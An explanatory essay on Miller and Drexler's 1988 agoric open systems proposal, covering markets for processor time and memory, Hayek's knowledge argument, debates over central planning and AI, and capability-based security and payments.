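# Agoric Open Systems: The 1988 Proposal for Markets Inside Software

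## What did the 1988 papers propose?

In 1988 Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist, and K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, proposed that large software systems should run as markets. Programs would own resources such as processor time and memory, charge one another for services, and pay for whatever they used. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) called such software *agoric*, after the agora, the meeting and market place of a Greek city. That paper and two companions appeared in *The Ecology of Computation*, Bernardo Huberman's edited collection on computing in large networks.

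Words like "buy" and "pay" are shorthand here. When one program pays another, the computer lowers one balance and raises the other, and neither program needs to want money or understand what it is. The proposal did not depend on artificial intelligence, though Miller and Drexler hoped it would speed progress in that field.

### The computing ideas underneath

In the papers, an *object* is any program or part of a program that keeps its own data and interacts with the rest of the system only through messages. It can be a few lines long or as large as a database, and it can be written in any language. An object is like a bank account, which holds a balance and lets a customer only check the balance, deposit money, or withdraw money.

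Each of those requests is a *message*, and so is the answer that comes back. The sender doesn't learn how the receiver produced the answer, just as a diner who orders a meal doesn't learn how the kitchen cooked it.

*Encapsulation* is the guarantee that one object can read or alter another's contents only through messages the other accepts. Similarly, pharmacy customers can hand prescriptions across the counter but cannot go behind it and rearrange the shelves. Without encapsulation, a program can fail because another program changed its data, and its author may be unable to find the fault.

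The other two ideas concern scarce equipment. A processor can work on only a few programs at once, usually far fewer than are waiting for it, and *processor scheduling* means deciding which goes next. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) start from first come, first served, the usual rule at a post office with one clerk. Everyone reaches the counter eventually, but somebody with an urgent parcel waits behind somebody choosing stamps, and the rule offers no way to trade places. Another common rule, round-robin scheduling, gives every program the same short turn, over and over. *Markets and Computation* criticizes this rule because a program that splits itself into four gets four turns in each round, at the expense of all the others.

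*Garbage collection* means finding and freeing memory held by objects that nothing in use can still reach. Programs leave many such objects behind, and each one takes up memory until the collector frees it.

In an ordinary computer, the operating system or the programming language allocates processor time and memory by rules that its designers fixed in advance for all programs. Miller and Drexler wanted programs to allocate these resources among themselves, by bidding for processor time and paying rent for memory.

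### Open systems and agoric systems

The 1988 papers deal with *open systems*, meaning evolving software that runs across many computers and serves different owners with different goals. A manufacturer's ordering program, a supplier's stock database and a bank's payment service form an open system when they work together, because each changes on its own schedule and no single person is in charge of all three. Huberman's *The Ecology of Computation*, a short article that shares its title with the book, contrasts this with a closed system, where a central scheduler tracks the state of the whole machine and controls every program. In an open system, programs have to make their own decisions about the resources they use, based on information that may be incomplete, late or inconsistent.

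Miller and Drexler define an *agoric system* as a software system that uses market mechanisms and is built on secure ownership and exchange of information, access and resources among objects. Information means an object's contents, and access means the right to send messages to a given object. Resources are the physical means of computing, such as a block of memory or a slice of processor time.

Good programming practice in the 1980s already gave some protection to information and access. The 1988 papers proposed extending that protection to resources. An object that owns its memory and processor time has to bear the cost of its own activity, and it can sell what it does not need. Miller and Drexler expected this to help programmers too. Encapsulation already let a programmer work out what one part of a large system could do without studying the rest. Encapsulating resources as well would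 let the programmer work out how long that part would take and how much it would cost.

### The authors and the three papers

When the papers came out, Miller worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and Drexler was at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a visiting scholar at Stanford. In an interview published by Agoric, a company he later co-founded, Miller said they met around 1979 at a conference on space industry in Princeton. Drexler was presenting work on solar sails for spacecraft, and Miller was then working on Xanadu, an early project for publishing linked documents over a worldwide network.

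Phil Salin, an economist and entrepreneur, introduced Miller and Drexler to the work of the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people act on knowledge that no central planner could gather. Salin also founded AMIX, an online marketplace for information, in the mid-1980s. According to Reason's *Before the Web*, a documentary on the period, the economist Don Lavoie named their circle the "High Tech Hayekians".

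Miller traces the agoric work to a conversation with Drexler. Miller was explaining why encapsulation was so useful in programming, and Drexler replied that it sounded like Hayek's account of why property rights are useful. The two began exploring computational markets in 1983. In 1988, in the acknowledgments to *Markets and Computation*, they thanked half a dozen thinkers for the ideas behind the paper, "most especially" Hayek.

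They were also thinking about computers far more powerful than any they could use. Drexler expected nanotechnology to yield desktop computers more powerful than a billion mainframes of the day, and Miller recalled in the interview that central planning seemed hopeless to them at that scale. This helps explain why the papers describe such elaborate mechanisms for a problem few programmers in 1988 would have thought they had.

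*Markets and Computation* presents the general framework. It compares computers with economies, sets out what hardware and software must guarantee before objects can trade, and describes agents that would handle business dealings for simple programs. At the end, Miller and Drexler forecast a market open to the public, in which software authors earn royalties whenever someone uses their work. They expected interactions among programs and people to make such a system as a whole behave more and more intelligently.

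*Incentive Engineering* contains the algorithms. Drexler and Miller describe an auction for processor time and a system that charges rent for memory and evicts objects that cannot pay. They call these rules *initial market strategies* and liken them to scaffolding, because they are simple defaults that get a market started and that better rules can later replace. The defaults had to let ordinary programs run reliably and also produce prices that reflected real costs, so that more sophisticated programs could base sensible decisions on them.

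In the remaining paper, *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) ask what kind of evolving system could best produce software more capable than anything people can design directly. They compare biological ecosystems, human markets and EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. They favour a market in which the programs themselves collect the rewards of success.

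### One request, followed through the market

*Markets and Computation* briefly sketches how such a market might work. The owners of machine resources charge objects for using them. Objects pass these costs on to the objects they serve, and may add a royalty. The user at the end of the chain pays the total.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a metal bracket will hold a certain load. The engineer's request goes to a modelling program, which needs the strength of the metal and asks a materials database for it. In the papers' terms the modelling program is here the *client*, the object that uses a service, and the database is the *consultant*, the object that provides it. Both run on a machine that belongs to somebody else. With invented prices, in cents, the accounts might look like this:

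| Object | Owes the machine's owner | Owes its consultant | Adds as royalty | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials database | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Modelling program | 10 | 3 | 4 | 17 |

Each object sets its price by the same sum:

price = machine charges + consultants' fees + royalty

The consultant's fee of 3 cents also consists of machine charges and a royalty, so the whole bill divides into these two kinds of payment. Of the engineer's 17 cents, 12 go to the machine's owner, 4 to the modelling program's author and 1 to the database's author. The engineer sees one price and need not know that the database exists. If a rival database charged 2 cents for equally good figures, the modelling program could switch to it and either cut its own price or keep the difference.

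If the engineer owns the machine and both programs, the 17 cents the engineer pays as a user come back as 12 cents in machine charges and 5 cents in royalties. As Miller and Drexler put it, currency "simply circulates inside the system". Charging this way uses up only the computing time needed for the bookkeeping.

The reason to charge programs for resources is the information that prices provide. The modelling program could query the database for every bracket, or it could keep the last answer in memory in case the next bracket uses the same metal. The better choice depends on how badly other programs need that memory at the moment, which the price of memory summarizes. Prices also help the owner, who should buy more memory if it keeps costing more inside the system than in the shops. Miller and Drexler were cautious about this benefit, writing that the circulating money would provide useful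 information, "one hopes". The benefit depends on programs responding to prices, since a machine whose programs all ignored them would do the extra bookkeeping without gaining anything from it.

Many readers in 1988 would have remembered being charged for computer time on time-sharing machines, which many people used at once and where time was rationed. *Markets and Computation* has a wry passage about begging for hundreds of dollars' worth of computer time to edit a document late at night. The proposal was not meant to bring that back. Under it, the machine charges the software objects, and an owner who uses only their own equipment pays nothing on balance. A personal computer that would otherwise sit idle might earn money by doing work for strangers.

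The weakest part of the proposal was payment between machines whose owners distrust each other. Within one machine, the system can maintain an official currency. Between machines, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure method that didn't need a third machine, trusted by both sides, to act as a bank and confirm each transfer. They did not expect a single standard currency, and imagined many local ones with exchange rates between them. In an interview published by Agoric, Miller acknowledged that the papers assumed secure electronic money and tiny payments "without really exploring how to achieve that".

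### How much the authors claimed

Miller and Drexler call for the "wholesale importation of economic models and metaphors" into computing, "at least on a trial basis". Their design keeps some central control, and they write that computational markets will consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

The islands exist because trading takes work. Somebody has to keep the accounts, compare offers and check that the goods arrive, and for a small enough transaction this work uses more resources than any better decision could save. The modelling program in the example might contain thousands of small routines, which would call one another free of charge, under ordinary instructions from their programmer. The program would buy and sell only at its border. Drexler and Miller did not expect explicit rent to be economical for very small objects, and they left it to competition to determine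 how large an island should be.

Nobody had built an agoric system when the papers appeared. *Markets and Computation* treats market-style software as a fairly obvious idea, and a section of the paper gives several reasons why it didn't exist yet. Better programming tools had so far let small teams who trusted each other write ever larger programs, so the need was not yet pressing. Markets help least in small systems, which are also the easiest place to try something new. And the big research networks served universities and government, where useful software already earned its authors a reputation, if not money. These reasons are plausible, but there would also have been no agoric systems if the overhead of trading always outweighed the gain.

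The proposal also needed a programming language for open systems that let objects own and trade basic computing resources, and none yet existed. The closest work was Yeshayahu Artsy's operating-system design, in which programs could own and exchange slices of processor time, but it did not yet suit networks of many machines.

Miller and Drexler could draw on the long record of human markets, some laboratory experiments with simple auctions, and their own algorithms on paper. They described the algorithms as a proof of concept, "or at least evidence-of-concept". They were more cautious in *Comparative Ecology*, where they called many of their points "merely initial hypotheses to be tested". They recommended the test that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had used for his computer tournaments, in which rival programs played a simple game of cooperation and betrayal: "run a system and open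 it to outside contributors".

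## Why would large software systems need prices?

An ordinary operating system shares out processor time and memory by fixed rules, so Miller and Drexler had to explain why anyone should replace those rules with a market. They took most of their explanation from Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, applying it to programs instead of people. Three successive sections of *Markets and Computation* open with quotations from Hayek.

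### From scattered knowledge to prices

To allocate processor time well, a scheduler would need to know how much each waiting job is worth and how well another machine would serve it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that no central body could have this kind of knowledge. For example, a shipper knows which lorry will travel half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which surplus stock could cover a shortage. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs the conditions behind his claim: the relevant facts are spread among many people, much of what they know concerns a particular time and place, and it often changes too fast for a central body to use.

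In the software version, programmers hold the knowledge. One knows that a simulation runs far faster on a certain kind of hardware, and another knows that a nightly report can wait until morning. Miller and Drexler expected such facts to be spread among thousands of programmers, and thought the best place to put them was in the programs themselves. An operating system's designer, working years earlier, could not have known them. Hardware was also growing more varied. *Markets and Computation* lists everything from vector supercomputers and neural-net simulators to millions of personal computers, linked by satellites, phone lines and "people carrying floppy disks".

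These are reasons to let programs make their own decisions. Hayek made the same case for people in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), arguing that the law should secure each person a known range of free decision so that they can make the fullest use of what they know. The reason to add prices is that a program that decides for itself and pays nothing for memory has no incentive to leave any for the others.

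In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), Hayek argued that when people who each know only fragments deal with one another, they can bring about prices that correspond to costs. To set those prices deliberately, someone would need to know all the fragments. In an essay that Miller and Drexler quote from a 1978 collection, Hayek added that local knowledge becomes useful only when the people who hold it learn from the market what others want and how urgently they want it.

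Take a program that has worked out a result and may need it again. It can keep the result in memory or work it out afresh each time. The rule in *Markets and Computation* is to keep it whenever

rent for the memory < rate of requests × cost of recomputing

Suppose a program receives five requests an hour for a result that costs 2 cents to recompute. Storing the result is then worth up to 10 cents an hour. If storage rents for 8 cents an hour, the program keeps the result. If other programs bid the rent up to 12 cents, it discards the result and frees the space for them, without any information about what they are or do. In 1945, Hayek marvelled at "how little the individual participants need to know" to act correctly in a market (quoted in *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*).

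Miller and Drexler then connect prices with value. The cost of using a resource is whatever the rest of the system gives up by not having it, and in a competitive market the price should come close to that cost. So for any program:

value added = price of its output − prices of its inputs

A simulation that uses 6 cents of processor time and 3 cents of data and sells its result for 12 cents has added 3 cents of value. If it can get only 8 cents, it has wasted a cent's worth of resources, and its owner should shut it down or improve it. This rule depends on accurate prices. If nobody charges for a crowded network link, a program that clogs the link can make a profit while it slows everyone else down.

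Miller and Drexler emphasize the information that prices would give programs, rather than any incentive to work harder. They write that "the goal is not to make software sweat", and quote Hayek's 1978 remark that prices mainly guide people in "what to do". *Friedrich Hayek’s Economy of Knowledge* describes a price in Hayek's theory as both a message about scarcity and a motive to act on it, but software has no motives except the rules its programmers wrote.

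### Two jobs and two machines

Miller and Drexler's clearest example comes from a criticism of Enterprise, a scheduler that Thomas Malone and two colleagues had built for a network of office workstations. In Enterprise, a machine broadcasts a description of a task it wants done. Free machines reply with estimates of when they could finish, and the sender usually picks the earliest. The process resembles an auction without money, and rules fixed in advance settle any conflict.

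*Markets and Computation* describes a hypothetical case with two jobs and two Vax minicomputers. The high-priority job is a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, and the lower-priority job is a simulation of fluid flow. One machine is a fast 780 with an array processor, which is extra hardware for doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The other is a slower 750 without one. The theorem prover would run slightly better on the 780, but the simulation would run enormously better because the array processor suits its kind of arithmetic. Enterprise would give the 780 to the theorem prover because that job has higher priority.

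With some invented values, in cents per hour, the loss is easy to see:

| Job | Worth on the 780 | Worth on the 750 | Extra worth of the 780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover (high priority) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Fluid simulation (lower priority) | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Assigning the two machines by priority yields 10 + 1 = 11 cents of value an hour, while swapping the jobs yields 8 + 9 = 17. Priority shows only which job matters more, but the better assignment depends on how much value each job would lose by moving to the other machine.

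Now suppose the machines' owners charge for their use. Running on the 750 is worth so little to the simulation that it will offer almost nothing for that machine, which keeps the 750's price low. If the 780 costs 6 cents an hour and the 750 costs 1, the theorem prover comes out 4 cents ahead on the 780 and 7 cents ahead on the 750, so it takes the 750. The simulation comes out 3 cents ahead on the 780 and gains nothing on the 750, so it takes the 780. Any price difference between 2 and 8 cents leads to the same result. If the theorem prover is already running on the 780, the simulation can pay it to leave. A payment of 5 cents an hour would more than cover the 2 cents the theorem prover loses by moving and still leave the simulation 3 cents better off.

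The comparison is a little unfair to central planning, because a ranking is about the crudest possible plan. A scheduler that had all four numbers could do the same subtraction without any bidding. The example is still a good argument against using priorities alone, and Malone himself accepted that prices might be a useful addition to Enterprise. A market's advantage over a better-informed scheduler depends on whether the scheduler can get the numbers.

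### Where trading stops paying

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why people work in firms, where managers give orders, if prices coordinate so well. He answered that using a market is costly. Traders must find each other, agree on terms, keep accounts and guard against being cheated, and a firm saves much of this expense by giving instructions instead. Managers still face Hayek's problem, since they often know less about a job than the people who do it, but they accept some ignorance to avoid the cost of trading.

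*Markets and Computation* applies this to software by dividing objects into three sizes. For very small objects, even the simplest bookkeeping uses more resources than it could save. For medium-sized objects, bargaining has too much overhead, but accounts still help whoever does the planning. For large objects, the overhead of both bookkeeping and bargaining is a small percentage of what is traded, so a market may be worth having.

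Suppose accounting and bargaining together cost 0.11 cents per transaction, and choosing by price saves 5 percent of a transaction's value. Trade is then worthwhile only for transactions above 0.11 / 0.05 = 2.2 cents. Halving the overhead would lower this threshold to 1.1 cents, so better bookkeeping should lead to smaller firms of objects and more trade between them. Miller and Drexler gave no figures, which leaves a large gap in the argument. If the threshold were higher than the value of transactions in any system people actually build, the argument would be correct but have no practical use.

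Malone thought that computer markets could avoid many of these costs. Human traders need elaborate contracts because some of them cheat, but a programmer can write programs that don't. Miller and Drexler replied that this works when one person or team writes all the programs. In an open system, many people write them, and they have reasons to take advantage of one another. A design that assumes honesty is safe, roughly speaking, only within a single firm. This reply seems to deserve more weight than the point about size, since faster machines and better tools don't make strangers' interests agree.

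Miller and Drexler also rely largely on the threshold to explain why there were no agoric systems in 1988, when better tools still let small, trusting teams manage without markets. They expected this to change as networks connected more people's programs. They also expected automated programming systems, which they thought would at first have very little ability to plan or to understand a large design, and so would need strong boundaries between the parts of a system even more than human programmers do. Their account is reasonable, but tools had kept pace with growth until then, and it doesn't indicate when they would stop.

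### Could programs just report to a planner?

Hayek's argument relies on the premise that people have knowledge they cannot easily write down. In software, much of the equivalent knowledge is already data. An operating system can measure how much memory a program uses and how long it runs, and a programmer can attach a deadline to a request. The premise is therefore weaker for software, at least on a machine with one owner.

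Miller and Drexler knew of a working example, a factory scheduler written by Harris, Yu and Harris. Each order came with a formula stating its requirements and the acceptable trade-offs between them. A central program used the formulas to set prices and improve the schedule step by step. *Markets and Computation* reports that the scheduler could schedule an order with 150 processing steps over 90 resources in less than a minute. The formulas left no room for underhanded dealing. Miller and Drexler called this a simulated market rather than a real one, and suggested that such a scheduler could sell its services inside a real market.

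The Polish economist Oskar Lange had proposed something similar for entire countries in the 1930s. A planning board would post prices, raise them for goods in short supply and lower them for goods in surplus, and the managers of state firms would respond. Some thirty years later, Lange thought even this was out of date because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He saw the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, but conceded that some economies might have too many goods for any computer to handle.

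Later advocates of planning by computer went further. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997) answered Hayek directly, and their own scheme plans in physical quantities. Plans of this type usually start from an equation due to the economist Wassily Leontief:

x = Ax + d

Here x lists how much of each thing to produce, A lists how much of each thing is needed to make one unit of every other, and d lists what final users want. If users want 100 modelling runs and 50 database queries, and each run needs two queries, the database must answer 2 × 100 + 50 = 250. In software, someone could measure A by counting the queries. It is harder to find out d, and especially how much each user would give up to get a result sooner. Part of that knowledge is in the users' heads, and users who do not pay have an incentive to describe their work as urgent.

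Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with markets in simulated economies with 150 sectors. The score counted eleven kinds of failure, such as unmet demand, inequality and pollution, so lower was better. The planner averaged 0.10 in the main runs, compared with 0.31 for a simple market and 0.27 for a market with extra arbitrage and hedging. This is weak evidence for planning, as Fernández Salguero explains. The planner worked directly from the table of which industries supply which, but the market's firms didn't use it. In a typical simulated world, about 41 percent of sectors had no firm at all. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.

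The same paper includes a test of honest reporting, which a central scheduler for an open system would need. Participants who exaggerated did worse on average than those who told the truth, because audits penalized them. But the test covered only one pattern of exaggeration under one set of penalties. Fernández Salguero does not claim that the rule would work against other lies, or against groups of participants who lie together.

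Economists of the Austrian school, to which Hayek belonged, think most of this computing misses the point. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate*, a review of a book by Peter Boettke and two co-authors, stresses that the difficulty is knowledge, not computation. Boettke repeated the point in MEI's *Artificial intelligence will not allow us to centrally plan the economy* (2026), denying that the economy is a set of equations that enough computing power could solve. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, adds that abolishing the market also abolishes entrepreneurs, whose initiative no planner's AI could reproduce. Similarly, a planner with a complete table of today's software would still be missing the program that somebody might write next month if the price were high enough.

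Before Hayek, Ludwig von Mises had raised a different objection: real prices for things like machines and factories can form only when private owners trade them. Murphy warns in *Can AI Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?* that even Austrians confuse this objection with the knowledge problem. By Mises's standard, a computer whose hardware and programs all belong to one person has no real internal market. The owner sets the rules, creates the money and keeps all the profits, so the arrangement is rather like a small version of Lange's planned economy. It may still be a good way to run a computer, but the Austrian arguments give it little support. They apply much more directly to open systems, where the machines and programs have different owners.

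### What a bid measures

The Vax example assumed that each job could afford to bid what a machine was worth to it. Suppose the fluid simulation belongs to a student who has only 1 cent an hour to spend. The 780 is still worth 8 cents more than the 750 to the simulation, and only 2 cents more to the theorem prover, but the student cannot outbid the theorem prover. The theorem prover keeps the 780, and total value falls back to 11 cents. A high bid can reflect an urgent need or a large budget, and the price does not show which.

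Within an organization, somebody has to decide how much each user can spend. *Markets and Computation* describes an early scheme by the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland, in which people bid tokens, on paper, for blocks of computer time. Users with higher priority received more tokens, so the budgets kept the ranking that prices were supposed to replace. The prices still helped somewhat, since a user who lost a popular hour could buy a cheaper one, and a user with many tokens had some reason not to waste them on an hour that hardly mattered.

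Even with fair budgets, prices carry good information only under certain conditions. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi (2017) treat Hayek's market as an algorithm rather than a proof that governments should leave markets alone. In Fernández Salguero's summary, how well the algorithm works depends on institutions, competition and the kind of knowledge involved. If a network has only one array processor, the processor's owner has no competition and could charge a high price while leaving it idle half the day. Other programs would then avoid it as though it were scarcer than it is.

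### The High-Tech Hayekians

Economists at George Mason University in Virginia received the papers warmly. One of them, Don Lavoie, had written a history of the dispute between Mises, Hayek and Lange, so he knew the argument that Miller and Drexler were borrowing. In 1990 Lavoie and two graduate students, Howard Baetjer and William Tulloh, published "High-Tech Hayekians: Some Possible Research Topics in the Economics of Computation", an essay that introduced the agoric work to other economists of the Austrian school. The three welcomed the papers as a new use for Hayek's ideas and as a field in which economists and programmers could learn from each other.

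Their research group, the Agorics Project, studied how people develop software, especially the potential for markets in reusable components. It mostly produced writing. Baetjer later developed the theme in *Software as Capital* (1998), which treats programs as capital goods that embody their makers' knowledge. The group's enthusiasm shows that specialists in Hayek found the analogy sound, but it doesn't show that a computational market would work in practice.

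Tulloh and Miller later wrote a chapter for a memorial volume for Lavoie. According to a review from the Mercatus Center, they proposed the knowledge problem as the theme connecting Lavoie's work. Baetjer preferred the theme "Riches emerge in interplay".

### Does AI weaken the argument?

Machine learning has reopened the question for human economies. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that even if Hayek was right about decentralization, that may no longer be true because of AI. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turned that suggestion into a model of a firm, such as a chain of cafés, whose headquarters and local managers must divide ownership of its assets.

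In the model, λ measures how much more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs the cafés together, with 1 meaning no gain. The other quantity, α, is the share of that yield a manager could obtain alone, and runs from 0 to 1. If a manager's local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the manager should own the café, which is Hayek's conclusion. If AI can record and transfer that knowledge, then with two managers central ownership is certain to do better whenever

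λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, coordination has to make effort 1.6 times as productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then limit how many of the N cafés headquarters can keep track of, and call that number K:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and the same α, central control is worthwhile only if λ exceeds about 6.2 when headquarters can follow two cafés, or about 1.24 when it can follow all ten. AI raises K, which makes central control worthwhile in more cases. Firms were already moving toward central control when Miller and Drexler were writing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples.

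Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might stay partly decentralized. Signals take time to travel, so a machine near an event can sometimes react before a distant one receives the signal. And no contract between machines can cover everything that might happen, so some machine must have the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen occurs. Both reasons apply to computer networks with little change.

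In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that the transfer could go the other way. In a franchise, the hard-to-copy knowledge is often at headquarters, which understands marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in a manual. AI could give a single café owner that expertise and make headquarters less necessary. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm supports large conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Davidson accepts that AI can ease the limits on how much information people can process, but still rejects central planning. A firm can plan internally because outside markets supply the prices it uses.

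According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek in July 2026 to argue that productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and that a centralized intelligence would struggle to gather it, just as a central planner would.

AI changes less for software than for cafés, because much of the information programs hold was already easy to copy in 1988. More capable planners could still let one owner coordinate more programs without internal prices, enlarging the islands of central direction that Miller and Drexler described. But separate owners would still have to agree on terms with one another, and would have reasons to keep some of what they know private.

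## In what sense does encapsulation give a program property?

Before two programs can trade, each must have something that the other cannot simply take. Miller and Drexler thought programmers had already partly met this condition by adopting encapsulation. In *Markets and Computation* they write that computer science "has reinvented the notion of property rights".

They support this with a short history. The first programs were like Robinson Crusoe on an empty island, where one mind could manage everything. As programs grew, they came to resemble autocratic households or bureaucracies, and bugs appeared because one part changed shared data in ways another part did not expect.

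Suppose a payroll program keeps its employees in alphabetical order. It finds a name by opening the list in the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. Then a programmer working on another part of the program writes code that adds a new employee, Adams, at the end. The search cannot find Adams, although each piece of code does what its programmer intended. If the list belongs to an object, other code can add Adams only by calling that object, and the object's code puts the name in the right place. The programmer who wrote the search can then count on the list being in order.

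### Hayek's sentence, rewritten for software

Miller and Drexler quoted a passage from Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* on why the law protects a sphere of free decision, and then paraphrased it for programs. They changed only a few words:

| | Hayek on law | Miller and Drexler on software |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | "each individual" | "each object" |
| What the protection covers | "a known range" of decisions | "a known space" for decisions |
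| Whose knowledge it puts to use | the individual's | the programmer's |
| What makes the facts reliable | "The law" | "Encapsulation" |

Encapsulation offers much the same main benefit as property: protection from interference gives people more facts to rely on when predicting the results of their actions. A farmer can sow a field in spring because nobody else may plough it in May, and the payroll programmer can write a fast search because nobody else can disturb the list.

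But Hayek's individual both has the knowledge and makes the decision. In software, the object decides using the knowledge of a programmer who may have finished work years earlier. The 1988 quotation also leaves out the end of Hayek's sentence, which Tulloh and Miller give in *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order*. In that part, Hayek stresses "concrete and often unique knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A programmer cannot know, for example, how busy a machine will be next Tuesday. To use that kind of knowledge, a running object needs resources it can trade and prices it can respond to, as well as private data.

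### Who can send messages to whom

An agoric system has to protect information, access and resources, and let objects exchange each of them by mutual consent. Information needs protection from copying, because otherwise other objects could read and copy a program's valuable code, and its author would lose the reward for writing it. It also needs protection from tampering, because otherwise no object could rely on another's future behaviour, or even on its own.

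Access takes the form of a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and gives the right to send it messages. Object A can get a capability for object B in only three ways:

1. A is born with it, because A's creator already had access to B.
2. A receives it in a message from an object that already has it.
3. A creates B.

So the modelling program in the earlier example can query the materials database only if its creator or another object gave it a reference. It cannot make up a memory address and use that instead. Capabilities let an object's creator limit which other objects can reach it, so a simple object can answer any message it receives without checking it first. Otherwise every object would have to verify every message, which would be too much overhead for an object a few lines long.

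The more common method is an access control list, a register of which users may do what. In *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh compare such lists to a community regulating its members' use of a shared resource, and capabilities to private property. They accept that regulation often works, but think it breaks down as users and uses multiply and administrators fall behind on requests for changes. The holder of a capability can pass it on without asking an administrator, which is convenient but also allows a careless holder to give it to the wrong program.

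These rules have to hold at the lowest level of the system. Almost any programming language can compute whatever another can, so a programmer could use an insecure language to write an *interpreter* (a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out) for a secure one. Objects running on this interpreter would be safe from one another, because the secure language has no instruction for directly accessing another object's data. But code written in the insecure language itself bypasses the interpreter and can overwrite the objects' data in memory.

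Miller and Drexler explain that security depends on what programs cannot do, and that adding an interpreter does not restrict the code beneath it. The protection therefore has to come from a language or operating system that constrains every object on the machine. A machine's owner could still open the case, so Miller and Drexler also proposed tamper-resistant hardware.

### Processor time as a commons

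An object can have private data and well-guarded references and still get nothing done if other programs take all the processor's time. Round-robin scheduling makes this easy, because every process gets an equal turn, whoever owns it. Suppose ten owners run one process each, so that each gets a tenth of the processor. One of them then starts ten more. The machine now has 20 processes, and that owner's share is

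11 / 20 = 55 percent

The other nine owners each drop from 10 percent to 5. The greedy owner has broken no rule and touched no one else's data.

*Markets and Computation* therefore calls a processor under round-robin scheduling a commons, like a pasture where anyone may graze any number of animals. An owner with k processes, facing nine owners with one each, gets k/(k + 9) of the time. This share rises with k, so everyone has a reason to start more processes. If each of the ten owners starts with one process and adds ten, each still gets a tenth of the time, and the machine wastes time switching among 110 processes instead of ten.

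Suppose each owner has a right to a tenth of the processor's time. An owner who starts ten more processes has to divide that tenth among eleven, which leaves each process with less than 1 percent of the processor's time and takes nothing from other owners. An operating system could do this without a market by sharing time equally among owners instead of processes. If owners can also trade, they can sell time to someone who needs it more.

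A program with a deadline could buy the right to, say, 5 milliseconds at any point in the next second, instead of at a particular moment. Miller and Drexler expected this to be cheaper than a fixed slot, because it gives the seller more freedom to serve other customers. They assumed that an honest seller would not sell more time than it could be sure of delivering.

### Prices as an interface for cost

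Miller and Drexler distinguish a program's *competence*, what it can do with enough resources, from its *performance*, how much it uses and how long it takes. An object's message protocol, which sets out the messages it accepts and the answers it returns, already gave programmers an interface for competence, but they had none for performance. To learn how a request would perform, a programmer had to study or time the object handling it and every other object that object used, and start again when any of them changed.

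Prices would fill this gap. Suppose a photo-album program pays a face-finding program 0.2 cents per picture. Processing 500 pictures will cost 100 cents, and the album's programmer can work this out without knowing how much memory the face-finder uses. If memory becomes expensive, the face-finder's author can switch to a method that needs less, and the album's programmer will notice at most a new price.

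A single price leaves out speed, so the parties have to agree on that separately. Some jobs are also hard to price in advance. A theorem prover, for example, might finish in a second or run for a week. The consultant bears that risk under a fixed fee, but metered charges shift it to the client, and the programmer then has to think about what happens inside the consultant again.

### Paying a stranger's machine

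Miller and Drexler relied on trusted banks for payments between machines, because a stranger has no reason to trust a balance stored on the buyer's machine, where the buyer's owner could change it. The buyer tells the bank to transfer the money, the bank adjusts both accounts, and the seller checks with the bank before doing the work. Each check adds overhead, so regular trading partners have a reason to build up trust and check less often.

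Miller and Drexler expected local currencies, which would also need converting. If one bank's credits trade at 0.8 of another's, a program that charges 10 of the stronger credits would charge 12.5 of the weaker. Conversion would add to the overhead of each transaction, though they cite an argument that several currencies would be more stable than one.

Miller and colleagues later wrote the core of such a bank in twenty lines of JavaScript. To pay Bob 10 dollars, Alice creates a purse at the bank, moves 10 dollars into it and sends Bob a reference to it. Alice may have kept a copy of the reference and could still empty the purse, so Bob has the bank move the 10 dollars into a purse that Alice cannot reach. The bank's code changes the two balances only after checking that Alice's purse is one of the bank's own, holds the right currency and has enough money in it.

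### Where the comparison fails

The purses show how a capability differs from most property. Someone who sells a car no longer has it, but an object that sends a capability keeps its own copy. As Miller and colleagues put it, in computing "sharing is easy, but exclusivity is hard". In the physical world sharing is harder, and people need partnerships, easements and other legal devices to do it. A capability on its own is therefore more like a house key than a house. To make ownership exclusive, another object, such as the bank, must record who owns what.

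Nick Szabo's *Scarce Objects* (2004) raised a related and good objection to relying on capabilities alone. An ordinary capability does not limit how many times it can be used, so a program with access to a database can query it once or a million times. Szabo proposed tickets that allow a fixed number of uses, with a server that keeps a list of cancelled tickets so that nobody can use one twice. Miller and Drexler had also asked for ownership of resources, but capabilities were much closer to working software in 1988.

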